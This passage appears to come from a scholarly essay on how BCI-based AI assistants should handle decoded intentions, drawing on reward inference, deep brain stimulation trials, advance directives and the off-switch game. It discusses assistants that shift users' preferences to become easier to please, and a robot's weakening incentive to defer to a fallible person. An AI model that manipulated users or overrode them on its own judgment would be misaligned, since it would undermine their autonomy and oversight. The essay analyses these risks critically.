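This reply is convincing about cost, but it doesn't remove the normative assumption, because the assistant would learn any bias in the ratings. A developer would also need to show that the brain signals improve on clues that are easier to collect. The hour, the recipient and the wording might predict the morning rating just as well, and comparing predictions with and without the neural data would test this. None of the experiments on cursors, robots and drivers made such a comparison, because none of them asked people later what they endorsed.

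The fourth premise is therefore plausible only in a weaker form. If a user has rated enough of his messages at times when he trusts his own judgment, a device may be able to predict which messages he will disown. But it cannot determine from his choices or brain signals alone when he trusts his judgment. The man in version C has partly supplied that information by giving his instruction on a calm day.

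### Critics of preferences as the target

All these methods try to infer the preferences behind a person's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They criticise the common view that an AI system serves a person well if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. Supporters of this view already admit that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, change over time and can be antisocial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers cannot deal with these problems properly while they treat preferences as basic, whether in describing what exists, choosing what to measure or setting the standard to meet.

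Their criticism applies to reward inference's assumption that only one of the four explanations of the man's behaviour is true. He may love his brother and also be furious with him, and he may have no settled preference about writing until he has thought it through. In that case, the assistant has no hidden ranking to discover, however much data it collects.

An alternative is to judge an assistant by the standards of its job, as people judge an interpreter or a secretary. A good secretary who had agreed not to post angry letters at night would not need a theory of her employer's deepest wants to know that such a letter should wait. This approach would help with version C, where an agreement exists. It would help less with versions A and B, because the assistant would still have to determine whether the man was giving an instruction. Somebody also has to set the standards, which will include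 normative assumptions, though people can at least read and dispute them.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

Reward inference has a further problem if the assistant influences the preferences it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) replaces the single fixed reward function of standard models with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences. The same event can be good under one value of θ and bad under another, and the assistant's actions can change θ.

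The earlier example of the man and the gentle drafts shows the difficulty. Suppose he prefers blunt messages, and the assistant can write drafts that he endorses 60 percent of the time. After months of gentle drafts, he comes to prefer gentle messages, which are easier for the assistant to write, and he endorses 90 percent of them. Changing his preferences was an improvement if each draft is judged by the preferences he has when he receives it. But he would have accepted only 20 percent of the gentle messages under his original preferences, so by that standard the assistant should have left his preferences unchanged.

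Neither standard is satisfactory. The first rewards the assistant for making its user easier to please. The second prevents manipulation but would also penalize the assistant if the man reconciled with his brother and was glad of it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment and found that each might permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier identified a related incentive. If a program assigns even a small probability to a changed person truly wanting what he now pursues, it may gain by changing him, provided his new wants are easy enough to satisfy.

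Economists face the same choice between earlier and later preferences. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the right choice depends on why the preferences changed. The original preferences seem the right standard if the person has given in to temptation, and the new ones if his circumstances have changed, for instance through illness or parenthood. This matters for people with ALS, whose views about privacy or dependence may change for good reasons as the disease progresses. But the assistant would have to know what caused the change. The man's anger looks like temptation if he is just tired, and like a response to new circumstances if he has just found out that his brother took his money.

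*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly form their preferences through interacting with the system, rather than only revealing them. It also holds that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, which makes it unclear which level should have authority. A developer who measures only satisfaction cannot tell whether an assistant respects the user's agency or gets the user's approval by shaping what the user wants. Randomly varying the drafts, as in the trial with the invitations, could at least let the developer estimate how much of a change in the user's preferences the assistant had caused.

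## Acting against an urge on the user's earlier instruction

The man in version C had told his assistant on a calm day that he did not want to write to his brother in anger at night. No speech BCI acts on instructions like this yet, but surgeons have implanted a device that does something comparable for food cravings. It detects a signal linked to an urge the patient wants help resisting, then stimulates the brain to weaken that urge.

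### The signal in mice

The device works on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes active when an animal expects a reward. In *Closing the loop on impulsivity via nucleus accumbens delta-band activity*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2018) put electrodes there in six mice and gave them fatty food for an hour a day. By the tenth day all six were bingeing, which the researchers defined as eating more than a quarter of the day's calories in that hour. By then, slow oscillations of 1 to 4 cycles a second were about 30 percent stronger in the two seconds before a mouse started eating the fatty food than over the whole hour. The researchers found no such increase before the mice ate ordinary chow.

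They then programmed a device to stimulate the region for ten seconds whenever these oscillations rose 20 percent above baseline, and the mice ate less of the fatty food. Continuous stimulation also reduced their eating, but it made them spend less time with an unfamiliar young mouse. Stimulation triggered by the oscillations had no significant effect on that time. The same number of bursts at random times did not significantly affect eating, so the timing seems to matter.

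The detector caught 124 of the 179 times that a mouse approached the fatty food (69 percent), but it also triggered stimulation 685 times when no mouse was approaching. By these counts, about 85 percent of the stimulations were false alarms, although the article's discussion puts the share at roughly a quarter.

Wu and colleagues also recorded from one human patient, who was having surgery for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patient played a game for money, and the slow oscillations were stronger than at baseline when a large win was possible. This supports the existence of the signal in people, but it was a response to the prospect of money, and the patient had no reason to disown the wish to win.

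### Three women with implants

Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022), in *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, tried the treatment on two women with binge eating disorder. Both had severe obesity despite a gastric bypass and frequent episodes of loss-of-control eating, in which a person feels that she cannot stop. Surgeons implanted electrodes on both sides of the brain and connected them to a stimulator that NeuroPace makes for epilepsy.

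For the first six months, the researchers mainly recorded brain activity. In the laboratory, a psychiatrist lowered each woman's mood before she ate from a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favourite foods. Oscillations of 2 to 8 cycles a second grew stronger in the two seconds before bites she took while out of control, but not before bites of a standard meal. At home, each woman swiped a magnet over the implant when she had a craving and was about to eat, to save a recording of the preceding minute or two. She also rated her craving, hunger and loss of control in a diary. The researchers labelled a moment a loss-of-control event if she reported strong craving without hunger.

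This label is closer to what an assistant needs than the labels in the cursor and robot experiments, because it draws on what the women said about their own urges. It is still a proxy, because someone who is full after dinner may crave a slice of birthday cake and be happy to eat it.

Once treatment began, the device checked every two seconds whether the slow signal exceeded its average over the previous two minutes by a set margin. If it did so on both sides of the brain at once, the device stimulated for ten seconds. This happened about 400 times a day, or 2,800 times a week. Before treatment, the women had reported four or five loss-of-control episodes a week. A single episode may contain many detections, but most of the stimulation must have come outside these episodes.

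Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal was sensitive but not always specific to craving. In a sample of the first woman's detections, they found a rise in slow activity in 67 of 90 detections around reported episodes, but also in 84 of 133 from scheduled recordings while she was awake. Similar activity occurs during sleep, so they allowed stimulation only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.

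After six months of stimulation, the women reported 80 and 87 percent fewer episodes and had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms without dietary instructions. One no longer met the criteria for binge eating disorder, and neither had a serious adverse event. Freethink's *Electrically stimulating the brain helps stop binge eating* reports that one of them, Robyn Baldwin, still thought about food but said "I'm no longer a craving person". *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity* (Barbosa, Kuijper and colleagues, 2022) describes a participant who felt more in control within a day of starting stimulation. Her weekly episodes fell from 12 to 5 over twelve weeks.

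The latest results make the signal harder to interpret. *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi, Nho and colleagues, 2025) reports on a third woman, who was taking tirzepatide for diabetes. The drug can also reduce weight. Her implant was recording but had not yet begun to stimulate. In months 2 to 4 after surgery, she reported five episodes of severe food preoccupation, and the slow signal was no stronger during the recorded episodes than when she was relaxed. In months 5 to 7, the signal appeared and she reported eleven episodes, although she was by then taking the maximum dose.

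A device relying on this signal would probably have missed her early episodes. The signal also appeared several weeks before her cravings were at their worst, so it may indicate a vulnerable period rather than a particular urge. In the first two women, the difference between craving and rest had disappeared after months of stimulation, although they still reported some severe episodes.

Choi and colleagues also broadened the label to include any intense craving, whether or not the woman was hungry, because they now think the distinction between eating from hunger and eating for pleasure is too simple. That is a reasonable view of appetite, but the broader label is more likely to include cravings that the person doesn't want to resist.

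### What three patients can show

The trial shows that surgeons can implant such a device, that it can respond to a brain signal for months, and that two people felt better while using it, but two people are too few to establish how often the treatment works. If two out of two patients improve, the true rate of improvement could still be as low as 22 percent, because at that rate both would improve about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Similarly, the true rate of serious adverse events could be as high as 78 percent even though neither person had one.

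It is also uncertain whether the stimulation caused the improvement. The researchers hid the settings from the women during early testing, but not during the months when they measured the outcome. The women had spent half a year noticing their cravings and writing them down, which might have helped by itself. The researchers also didn't test the same number of bursts at random times, a comparison that was informative in mice. At 400 bursts a day, the treatment might work by making the region less excitable in general, rather than by interrupting individual urges.

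Rolle, Ng and colleagues (2023) report that connectivity of the accumbens during stimulation distinguishes loss of control from ordinary states. This connectivity might eventually provide a more specific trigger. The trial is still running, and its expected completion date is January 2028, according to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah.

### Ulysses and the advance directive

Precommitment means giving an instruction now to bind one's later self. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He told his sailors to plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begged for release. When the singing began, he begged, and they tightened the ropes.

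Psychiatric advance directives apply this idea to mental illness. A woman who has had several manic episodes can write down, while she is well, which treatments she would accept or refuse in the next one. She may add a self-binding clause, often called a Ulysses contract, asking doctors to treat her even if she objects at the time.

How firmly such a clause binds the user depends on the rules for cancelling it. In Washington State, a person with capacity, roughly the ability to understand and weigh the decision, can revoke her directive in writing. If she has lost capacity, she can revoke it only if she reserved that power when she signed. In England and Wales, people can likewise withdraw an advance refusal of treatment while they have capacity.

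These laws give less support to an assistant that resists its user than the comparison with Ulysses suggests. They mainly bind people who can no longer decide for themselves. A man who is angry at two in the morning can usually still decide for himself, and so can a woman who craves crisps. If the man's assistant followed the Washington rule, he could cancel his earlier instruction by writing "send it anyway". Acting against a competent adult's urges therefore has to be justified by what she asked for earlier, without any finding that she is incapable.

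### The argument for holding a user to an instruction

That case can be set out as follows:

1. The earlier instruction came from the user's own reflection.
2. The present urge is one that she foresaw when she gave it.
3. She asked the device to hold her to the instruction when such an urge came.
4. A request of this kind has authority over what she wants at the moment.
5. The device may therefore act against the urge.

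The women in the trial are a fairly good argument for acting against an urge on the user's earlier instruction. The third patient often ordered a meal or kept snacking although she wanted to resist, so she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She also agreed to brain surgery to get help, which suggests that her wish to resist was more than a whim.

### Who wrote the goal

The instruction might not be entirely the user's own. Before surgery, a psychiatrist talked with each of the first two women about what loss of control meant to her, and both had to learn to identify and record it. The researchers then chose which ratings counted, set the detection threshold and decided on the hours of stimulation. According to Decentrialz's *Responsive Neurostimulation For Loss Of Control Eating*, the trial admitted people by body mass index as well as by their eating, and NeuroPace is a collaborating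 sponsor.

None of this is sinister, since patients rely on experts to turn a complaint into something treatable, and these women were already distressed before the trial. But a patient's goal can differ from the clinic's. A patient might want to stop bingeing and have no interest in losing weight, while a clinic that judges success by weight would have a reason to keep increasing the stimulation after the binges had stopped.

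The same could happen with messages. If a company sets an assistant to hold back "hostile" messages by default, and the man never changes the setting, the company gave the instruction. He should at least have stated the rule in his own words and be able to see how the software applies it. Preferring him to be less angry doesn't entitle his sister or his carer to write the rule for him.

### Giving in or changing one's mind

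Someone who acts against an earlier resolution may have given in to the urge it was supposed to guard against, or she may have changed her mind. The philosopher Richard Holton has pointed out that temptation often works by changing a person's judgment. A dieter at a buffet, for example, may sincerely believe that one evening won't matter. So the device can't tell which has happened by asking the user whether she has changed her mind.

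Better clues are whether she has learned something new since she gave the instruction and whether her new view lasts after the urge has passed. A woman who decides in a calm moment before her daughter's wedding that she will eat what she likes there has changed her rule for that day. If the device treats her anticipation of the cake as a loss of control, it will be working against her.

False detections matter here because the accumbens signal also rises when people look forward to money. No study has shown that the signal distinguishes a craving the person rejects from one she welcomes. Even a perfect craving detector could not make this distinction, because behaviour and brain signals alone do not reveal which wants a person endorses.

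How much an error matters depends on what the device does next. The women tolerated hundreds of unnecessary stimulations a day. But the detector in the mice had a false-positive rate of about 36 percent, and an assistant that blocked that share of the man's ordinary messages would be useless to him. His rule requires less detection than the women's, because the assistant already has the hour and the recipient. It has to infer only whether he is angry, and it can use the text of the message to do so.

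### Whether the earlier self has authority

Suppose the man gave the instruction himself and the assistant has recognised his anger correctly. He still wants to send the message now, and it isn't obvious why what he wanted last week should count for more.

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He asks what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life goes well by one's own standards. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thinks her earlier view stands and the doctors should follow the document, even though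 she is happy.

Rebecca Dresser objected that people sign such documents without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and that many care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin assumes. She also thought doctors have duties to the patient in front of them, who has an interest in going on living. If the illness has changed Margo enough, she may not even be the same person who signed.

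Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed with Dworkin about what dementia removes. Many patients in the earlier stages can't survey their whole lives but can still value things. They don't just want something, but think that it is worth wanting and that they would be wrong to stop caring about it. Jaworska argues that carers should respect these present values and help patients act on them.

The man's earlier instruction has a stronger claim than Margo's in one respect, because he will probably return to his earlier outlook by breakfast, whereas her dementia means she will never return to the one she had when she signed. An assistant that holds his angry message is therefore acting on a view he held before and will most likely hold again. It doesn't have to decide permanently which self has authority, and if he still wants the message sent in the morning, he can say so.

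Dresser's worry becomes more serious as the instruction ages. A man who made his rule soon after a diagnosis of ALS may see his family differently three years later, when he depends on them for everything. An assistant should give more weight to a rule he made last week than to one he hasn't looked at in three years, and it could ask him from time to time whether he still wants the older rule.

Jaworska's point can count against enforcing the man's earlier rule. If he is just lashing out, the rule has a good claim to prevail. But if he thinks at two in the morning that his brother ought to hear the truth, he is expressing a value, and he is far more able to assess it than the patients whose values Jaworska defends. Arpaly's objection that an impulse can be wiser than the principle it breaks also applies. The earlier instruction therefore carries some authority, enough to justify an inconvenience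 but probably not enough to justify silencing him.

### Damping, delaying and refusing

A device can act against an urge by stimulating the brain to damp it, as in the trial. It can also delay a command for a set time and then let the user decide, or refuse to carry the command out. These three methods would have quite different results in version C.

| Response | What happens to the message | If the man had really changed his mind |
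|---|---|---|
| Damping | His anger fades and he probably doesn't send it | He loses the feeling that moved him to speak, and may not know why |
| Delaying | It waits until morning, when he can send or delete it | It arrives some hours late |
| Refusing | The assistant never sends it | He has to find another way to send it, if he has one |

Damping is the hardest to justify for the man, and current speech BCIs can't do it because they only record. His instruction was about writing to his brother, and he never asked to feel less angry. If his brother really was stealing from him, the anger would also have made the man do something about it. Mistaken damping also tends to go unnoticed, because once the urge is gone, the device no longer frustrates any wish of the user's, and he is unlikely to complain. Baldwin's remark that she is no longer a craving person describes a welcome change, but a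 man whose assistant had removed a justified anger might describe himself just as contentedly.

Damping the craving is easier to defend for the women in the trial. They experienced the craving itself as the problem, and they feed themselves with their own hands, so the device has no command to delay or refuse. They could also compare their lives before and after the stimulation began.

Refusing protects the man from sending a message he may regret, but he is paralysed and may have no other way to speak. Someone who asks a friend to hide his phone can still walk to his brother's house. A permanent refusal also goes beyond the man's instruction, which covered angry messages at night and left him free to write the next day.

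Delaying the message fits that instruction best. If the assistant holds it from two until eight in the morning, he doesn't write to his brother in anger at night, and he loses only six hours. He asked to be held to the rule but didn't say what should happen if he insisted, and a delay is the mildest way to handle that case. The assistant should tell him that it is holding the message and why. If he thought the message had gone, he could not object, and he might lie awake waiting for a reply.

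The delay can also apply to cancelling the rule. The man could cancel it immediately during the day, but a cancellation at night would take effect the next morning. He would have more control than Ulysses had at the mast, but he couldn't remove the rule at the time he made it for. The rule would need exceptions, such as for a message telling his brother that he can't breathe.

A paper on BCIs and autonomy, which Pömsl (2021) co-wrote and included in his thesis *Autonomie und neue biomedizinische Technologien*, takes a more hopeful view of such devices. It suggests that they could become an unusual addition to what Michel Foucault called technologies of the self, practices through which people gain distance from their passions so that they can act as they intend. Philosophers have recommended such practices since Aristotle and the Stoics.

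The suggestion suits a delay better than damping, because a person can have distance from a passion only while they still have it and can look at it. A device might create that distance without stimulation, by telling a woman that her craving signal is rising and leaving her to decide what to do. For the man, it could mean finding his message still unsent at eight o'clock and reading it before his brother does.

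## When the assistant should act, ask or wait

The man in version C told his assistant what to do about angry messages at night, but he has given it no instructions about most of what it decodes, and he could not foresee all of it. For each decoded intention, the assistant can act at once, ask him first, or wait for a clearer sign.

### A rule for ordinary cases

Let p be the probability that he endorses the act, B the benefit of doing it if he does, and H the harm of doing it if he doesn't. Let k be the cost of asking him, in time, effort and interruption. Suppose for now that his answer always matches what he endorses. The expected values are then:

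acting = pB − (1 − p)H

asking = pB − k

waiting = 0

Asking has the same benefit as acting and avoids the harm, but each question lowers the payoff by k. Suppose p is 0.9 and k is 0.2.

| Decoded intention | B | H | Acting | Asking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Send a message | 5 | 50 | −0.5 | 4.3 | 0 |

The assistant should switch on the lamp but ask before sending the message, although it is equally sure of both. Acting is better than asking when the expected harm of a mistake, (1 − p)H, is less than the bother of a question, k. To send the message without asking, the assistant would need p to be above 99.6 percent. Asking is better than waiting when pB is more than k. If the assistant detected a very faint sign at three in the morning that he wanted the lamp on, with p at 0.05, asking would be worth −0.15, so it should wait.

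The numbers are made up, and real ones would be hard to get. The probability p is the product of three others: that the decoded words are the ones he had in mind, that he meant to release them, and that he endorses releasing them. If these are 98, 97 and 95 percent, p is about 90 percent. The decoder's confidence covers at most the first, so the assistant would have to estimate the other two from how he has used it before and from ratings he gave later.

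B and H depend on what matters to him, so he should have a say in them too. He could sort actions by whether the assistant may take them without asking, which is easier than assigning numbers.

The time spent asking adds up quickly in conversation. Card and colleagues report that Casey Harrell produced 1,960,163 words in his 183,060 sentences, which is about 583 hours of speech at his average speed. If he had spent three seconds confirming each sentence, he would have needed another 153 hours, and his speed would have fallen from 56 to 44 words a minute. Unnecessary questions also make the necessary ones less useful, because someone who has approved a hundred prompts in a day is less likely to read the next one.

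### When he says yes and regrets it

The rule assumes that his answer shows what he endorses. This is reasonable for versions A and B. If the assistant asked whether to send a sentence it had decoded from noise, or one he was only rehearsing, he would say no. In version C he would say yes, because his answer comes from the same angry state as the message.

Let c be the probability that he confirms an act he doesn't endorse. The value of asking becomes:

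asking = pB − (1 − p)cH − k

With the three probabilities above, he meant to send about half of the messages he doesn't endorse. If he confirms all of those and rejects the rest, c is about 0.5 and asking is worth 1.8 instead of 4.3, which is still much better than sending messages without asking. But on a night when he is furious, p might be 0.3 and c 0.9, and asking would then be worth −30.2.

Asking twice would not help much, since a second "Are you sure?" a few seconds later would probably get a second yes. The assistant needs evidence from another time. He can supply it beforehand, as a standing instruction, or afterwards, if the assistant holds the message until he has calmed down. Suppose that an endorsed message loses D of its value by arriving late, and that his answer in the morning is reliable. Then:

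delaying = p(B − D) − k

With D at 1 and p at 0.3, delaying is worth 1. In an emergency, D is far larger than B, so the assistant should send the message at once. The formula assumes that his morning answer is the one that counts. No calculation can establish that, but he decided it himself when he gave his instruction.

### The argument for deferring to the user

Alignment researchers have studied a similar choice with assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used one to explain why a machine might let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action that is worth u to the person, but it is uncertain about u. It can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows u and allows the action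 only when u is positive, then deferring to them is worth at least as much as the better of the other two options:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about u. For the message, u is 5 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Sending it is worth −0.5 on average and switching off is worth 0, but deferring is worth 4.5, because the person would stop the bad messages and let the good ones through. That 4.5 is the value of asking before subtracting k, so the rule above amounts to an off-switch game in which each question reduces the payoff by k.

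The argument suits a neural interface assistant because the assistant's uncertainty about what its user wants gives it a reason to leave the user in charge. A developer who lets the assistant become too sure of what the user wants removes that reason.

But the result relies on the person judging correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot has less incentive to defer when the person makes mistakes. In the example, if the man would approve more than 90 percent of the messages he doesn't endorse, the robot would do better to switch off than to let him decide.

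This is troubling because the more errors an assistant attributes to its user, the stronger its case for overruling him, even if the errors are the assistant's own. For example, an assistant that learned Huckleberry Finn's preferences from his stated principles would have classed his lie to protect Jim as a mistake. An assistant therefore needs more than a low estimate of its user's judgment to justify overruling him. The man in version C had given his permission in advance, and that matters more than any estimate of how irrational he is at night.

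### Fast, guarded and slow assistance

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published in September, proposes a broader design with the same basic idea, that assistance should depend on both the evidence and the stakes. A supervisory layer chooses among three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Clear intent and low stakes | Completes words, smooths movements, reduces effort |
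| Guarded | Moderate uncertainty | Shows its confidence, ranks alternatives, limits the action or asks for a light confirmation |
| Slow | High uncertainty or high stakes | Asks for explicit confirmation, holds back, returns control or brings in a clinician |

The choice of mode m is a function π of five inputs:

m = π(E, U, S, F, G)

E is the decoder's evidence, U is uncertainty, S is the stakes, F is the user's state (such as fatigue), and G is the set of goals that the user or a clinician has defined. E and U help determine the simpler rule's p, S covers its H, and F affects its k.

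The design is meant to prevent what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting, in which a device adapts to short-term signs of success while drifting away from what the user wants over time. It has a two-part test. More or changed assistance must improve a short-term measure while worsening a longer-term outcome that the researchers specified in advance:

ΔP(proximal) > 0 while ΔG(durable) < 0

The assistance policy, or the way it behaves in practice, must also have changed over repeated use in response to the user's signals or choices. If a device interfered too much from the start and never changed, Nagarajan would call that over-assistance.

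For example, suppose an assistant learns that its user accepts short, agreeable drafts when she is tired, and so it offers her more of them. Over three months, the share of drafts she accepts rises from 70 to 90 percent, while the share of accepted drafts she still regards as her own a week later falls from 95 to 80 percent. This would be neuroadaptive overfitting, provided the decoder had not got worse. To rule that out, Nagarajan suggests giving different assistance policies the same decoded signals and comparing the results. Researchers could also reduce the assistance after a while and see whether the user still does well.

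The test is useful because it requires developers to measure something other than speed and acceptance. But like any later rating, it could miss cases where the assistant had changed what the user endorses.

*Slow-Fast BCI* is a proposal without trial data. Nagarajan presents it as a framework for testing and doesn't specify the function π, where most of the difficulty lies. In version C, the decoder's evidence is strong and its uncertainty low, so only the stakes or the man's own goals could trigger the slow mode. If the slow mode only asked him to confirm, he would. The design would help only if G included his instruction and the slow mode held the message back. Letting clinicians define goals makes sense in stroke rehabilitation, where a patient may need to struggle with a movement to relearn it, but not in a quarrel between brothers.

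### What AI copilots have achieved

Experiments on shared autonomy show how much users can gain when a machine acts on its guess without asking. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, recorded EEG from three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down. The participants moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets and had to hold it there for half a second. A copilot estimated their target from the cursor's path and pulled the cursor towards it. The researchers had trained the copilot in simulation by rewarding movement towards the correct target.

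With the copilot, the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review that cites the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. (The preprint gave 2.26 and 4.33.) Most of the gain came after people first touched a target. The median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 to 0.05 seconds, while the time to reach it did not change significantly.

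In a second task, the participants steered a robotic arm over a table. A camera located coloured blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of one, or put down the block it was holding when it came that close to a cross. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) shows that the paralysed man moved a single block correctly in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The healthy participants succeeded in 63 of 80 trials with the copilot and in 25 of 80 without it.

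The paralysed man also moved four blocks in a set order in about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). Over seven attempts, 93 percent of the blocks ended up in the right place, including those he first misplaced and then corrected. The review presents this share of blocks as his success rate on the task.

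These are large gains for a person who could not otherwise do the task. They may not extend to everyone, since the researchers stopped testing two other paraplegic volunteers after one day because their EEG did not change enough when they attempted leg movements. The researchers also assigned every goal, so the copilot only had to pick the right target from a short list. Acting without asking was sensible here, because the participants could put a wrong block back. But an arm that grasps whatever it comes near would also pick up a block that someone had paused over while deciding. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control may reduce the user's autonomy and cause frustration.

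*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared different levels of automation. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each directed a robot and had ten minutes to serve themselves particular food and drink. At the lowest level, they steered the robot with their gaze, looked at an object to select it, and imagined a movement to choose between two actions. At the middle level, they only had to look at a destination and the robot drove there. At the highest, they chose a meal and a drink by imagined movement and the robot did the rest.

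| Level of automation | Correct meals | Ran out of time | Wrong item served | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 15 | 10 | 3 | 483 seconds |
| Shared | 12 of 15 | 1 | 2 | 425 seconds |
| Full | 10 of 15 | 0 | 5 | 151 seconds |

The numbers of wrong items follow from the study's definition of failure, since any pair that failed without running out of time had received the wrong food or drink. Most pairs with little automation never got their meal. With full automation every pair got a meal, but a third got the wrong one. This difference matters for an assistant because failing to act is usually easier to put right than doing something the user did not want.

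The EEG decoder chose correctly between two options only 59 percent of the time, and full automation relied on it to select the item. The shared setting used gaze to select the object first, so a decoding error could do less damage. The difference between 12 and 10 correct meals was not statistically significant, and Douglas and colleagues say full automation might have done better with an eye tracker. The result supports using a reliable signal for the most important choice, but it doesn't show that shared control is better in general.

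Participants could cancel a choice by clenching their jaw, which the system detected with 96 percent accuracy. But when they cancelled one of two actions, the robot carried out the other, so they could not reject both. An assistant that offered the man only "send now" or "send later" would have the same defect, and he should always be able to choose to do nothing.

### What users say they want

Most participants in the kitchen study preferred full automation because it took less effort, though they wanted more feedback from the robot and a way to intervene. They reported a somewhat greater sense of control in the shared setting, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Douglas and colleagues point out that these participants were healthy, and that someone who relies on others for every meal might value control more. Participants also said that the right level of automation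 would depend on the task.

Researchers have recorded the preferences of only a few implant users, who often chose ease or speed. The man with the click detector preferred quicker clicks to fewer false ones, and Kunz and colleagues' participants preferred inner speech. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe a qualitative study in which prospective users of speech BCIs wanted a personalised language model that let them express their personality, especially with people close to them. Some also worried that the model might reveal too much.

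These preferences fit a policy of acting freely when mistakes do little harm. They are less informative about messages that a user might regret, because a false click during a spelling session is a much smaller mistake than sending such a message. Nagarajan also accepts that some users may deliberately choose speed over fine control. A developer should not treat that choice as an error to correct.

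### Whether BCI users should have to meet a higher standard

People who can type are free to send messages they will regret, without being asked to reflect first. If a paralysed man's assistant questions him or holds his messages back, he has to meet a stricter standard because he is disabled. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes a motor cortex decoder as "restoring a broken wire between intention and action", and a wire would carry his message without checking whether he stands by it.

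Asking for confirmation would do more than take extra time. A joke or a retort loses its point if it comes three seconds late. A man may find it humiliating if his device regularly asks him, in front of his family, whether he means what he says, and his family may start to doubt whatever he hasn't confirmed. Paralysis doesn't justify such doubt. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed, retain normal cognitive function and often report a relatively high and stable quality of life.

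For version C, this objection seems right about checks the user has not asked for, but not about the man's own instruction. Other people can set their email program to delay outgoing messages, and he should be able to have the same kind of help. Under an equal standard, such restraints would be available to him but off until he chose them.

The objection is much weaker against safeguards for versions A and B. Someone with working hands can rehearse a quarrel in bed without sending it, because she would have to pick up a phone and type the words. A gate that blocks noise and rehearsal gives a BCI user the same separation between thinking and sending. The comparison with a wire also overlooks the need for this separation. Kunz and colleagues detected some private inner speech in the motor cortex, which counts against the claim in *Superintelligence Superintimate* that the patient's private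 thoughts are in other brain regions and "remain untouched".

An AI layer changes the comparison further because it supplies some of the words and decisions. It makes sense for an AI agent that writes and sends anyone's email to check with them before sending something important. The right standard for a BCI assistant therefore depends on how much the machine contributed, whoever the user is. Harrell has good reason to expect a sentence to be treated as speech when his device decodes it from his attempt to say it word by word. But if an assistant expands "tell him no" into four paragraphs, it isn't disrespectful to ask Harrell to review them before they are sent.

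Medical consent is a harder case. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite decisions about life-sustaining treatment as an example where reliable communication is especially important. A doctor would normally go over such a decision with any patient, so asking a BCI user to repeat or confirm his answer is fair if the aim is to establish what he said, but demanding better reasons from him than from a patient who can speak would be unfair.

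The calculation should also include the harm to dignity. Suppose this raises k from 0.2 to 1. Asking about the lamp is then worth −0.1, so the assistant should not ask. Asking about the message is still worth 3.5, because one decoded message in ten would be unendorsed. But if better decoding and a good gate raised p to 0.99, sending the message would be worth 4.45 and asking only 3.95. Developers can therefore answer much of the objection by making the device reliable enough that it rarely has to ask.

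### Duties of loyalty and care

Users need some assurance that an assistant that judges when to ask will judge in their interest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI models that interpret brain data should have fiduciary duties, like those of a doctor or lawyer. The law imposes such duties on people who hold power over someone who can't easily check what they are doing. A BCI user is in a similar position because she can't see how the model interprets her signals, and it may act within milliseconds.

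The proposal includes three duties. Loyalty means putting the user's welfare ahead of profit or anyone else's interests and telling her about conflicts of interest. Care means designing, testing and monitoring the system competently and supporting her capacity to make informed decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little of her brain data as possible and sharing it only on terms she has agreed to. A guardian model, a supervising part of the system, would help keep the main model within these duties, including by stopping it from acting on preparatory brain signals alone. Laws and oversight bodies would reinforce these protections.

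Loyalty would rule out some serious abuses. If an assistant learned that its user is more likely to accept a purchase when he is tired, it could not time its suggestions to exploit this. Candour is a reason to tell the man when the assistant is holding a message. The duty of care also covers long-term effects, which matter because people can come to depend on an implant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose seizure-predicting implant had to be removed after the company that made it collapsed. She described losing it as "taking away a part of me".

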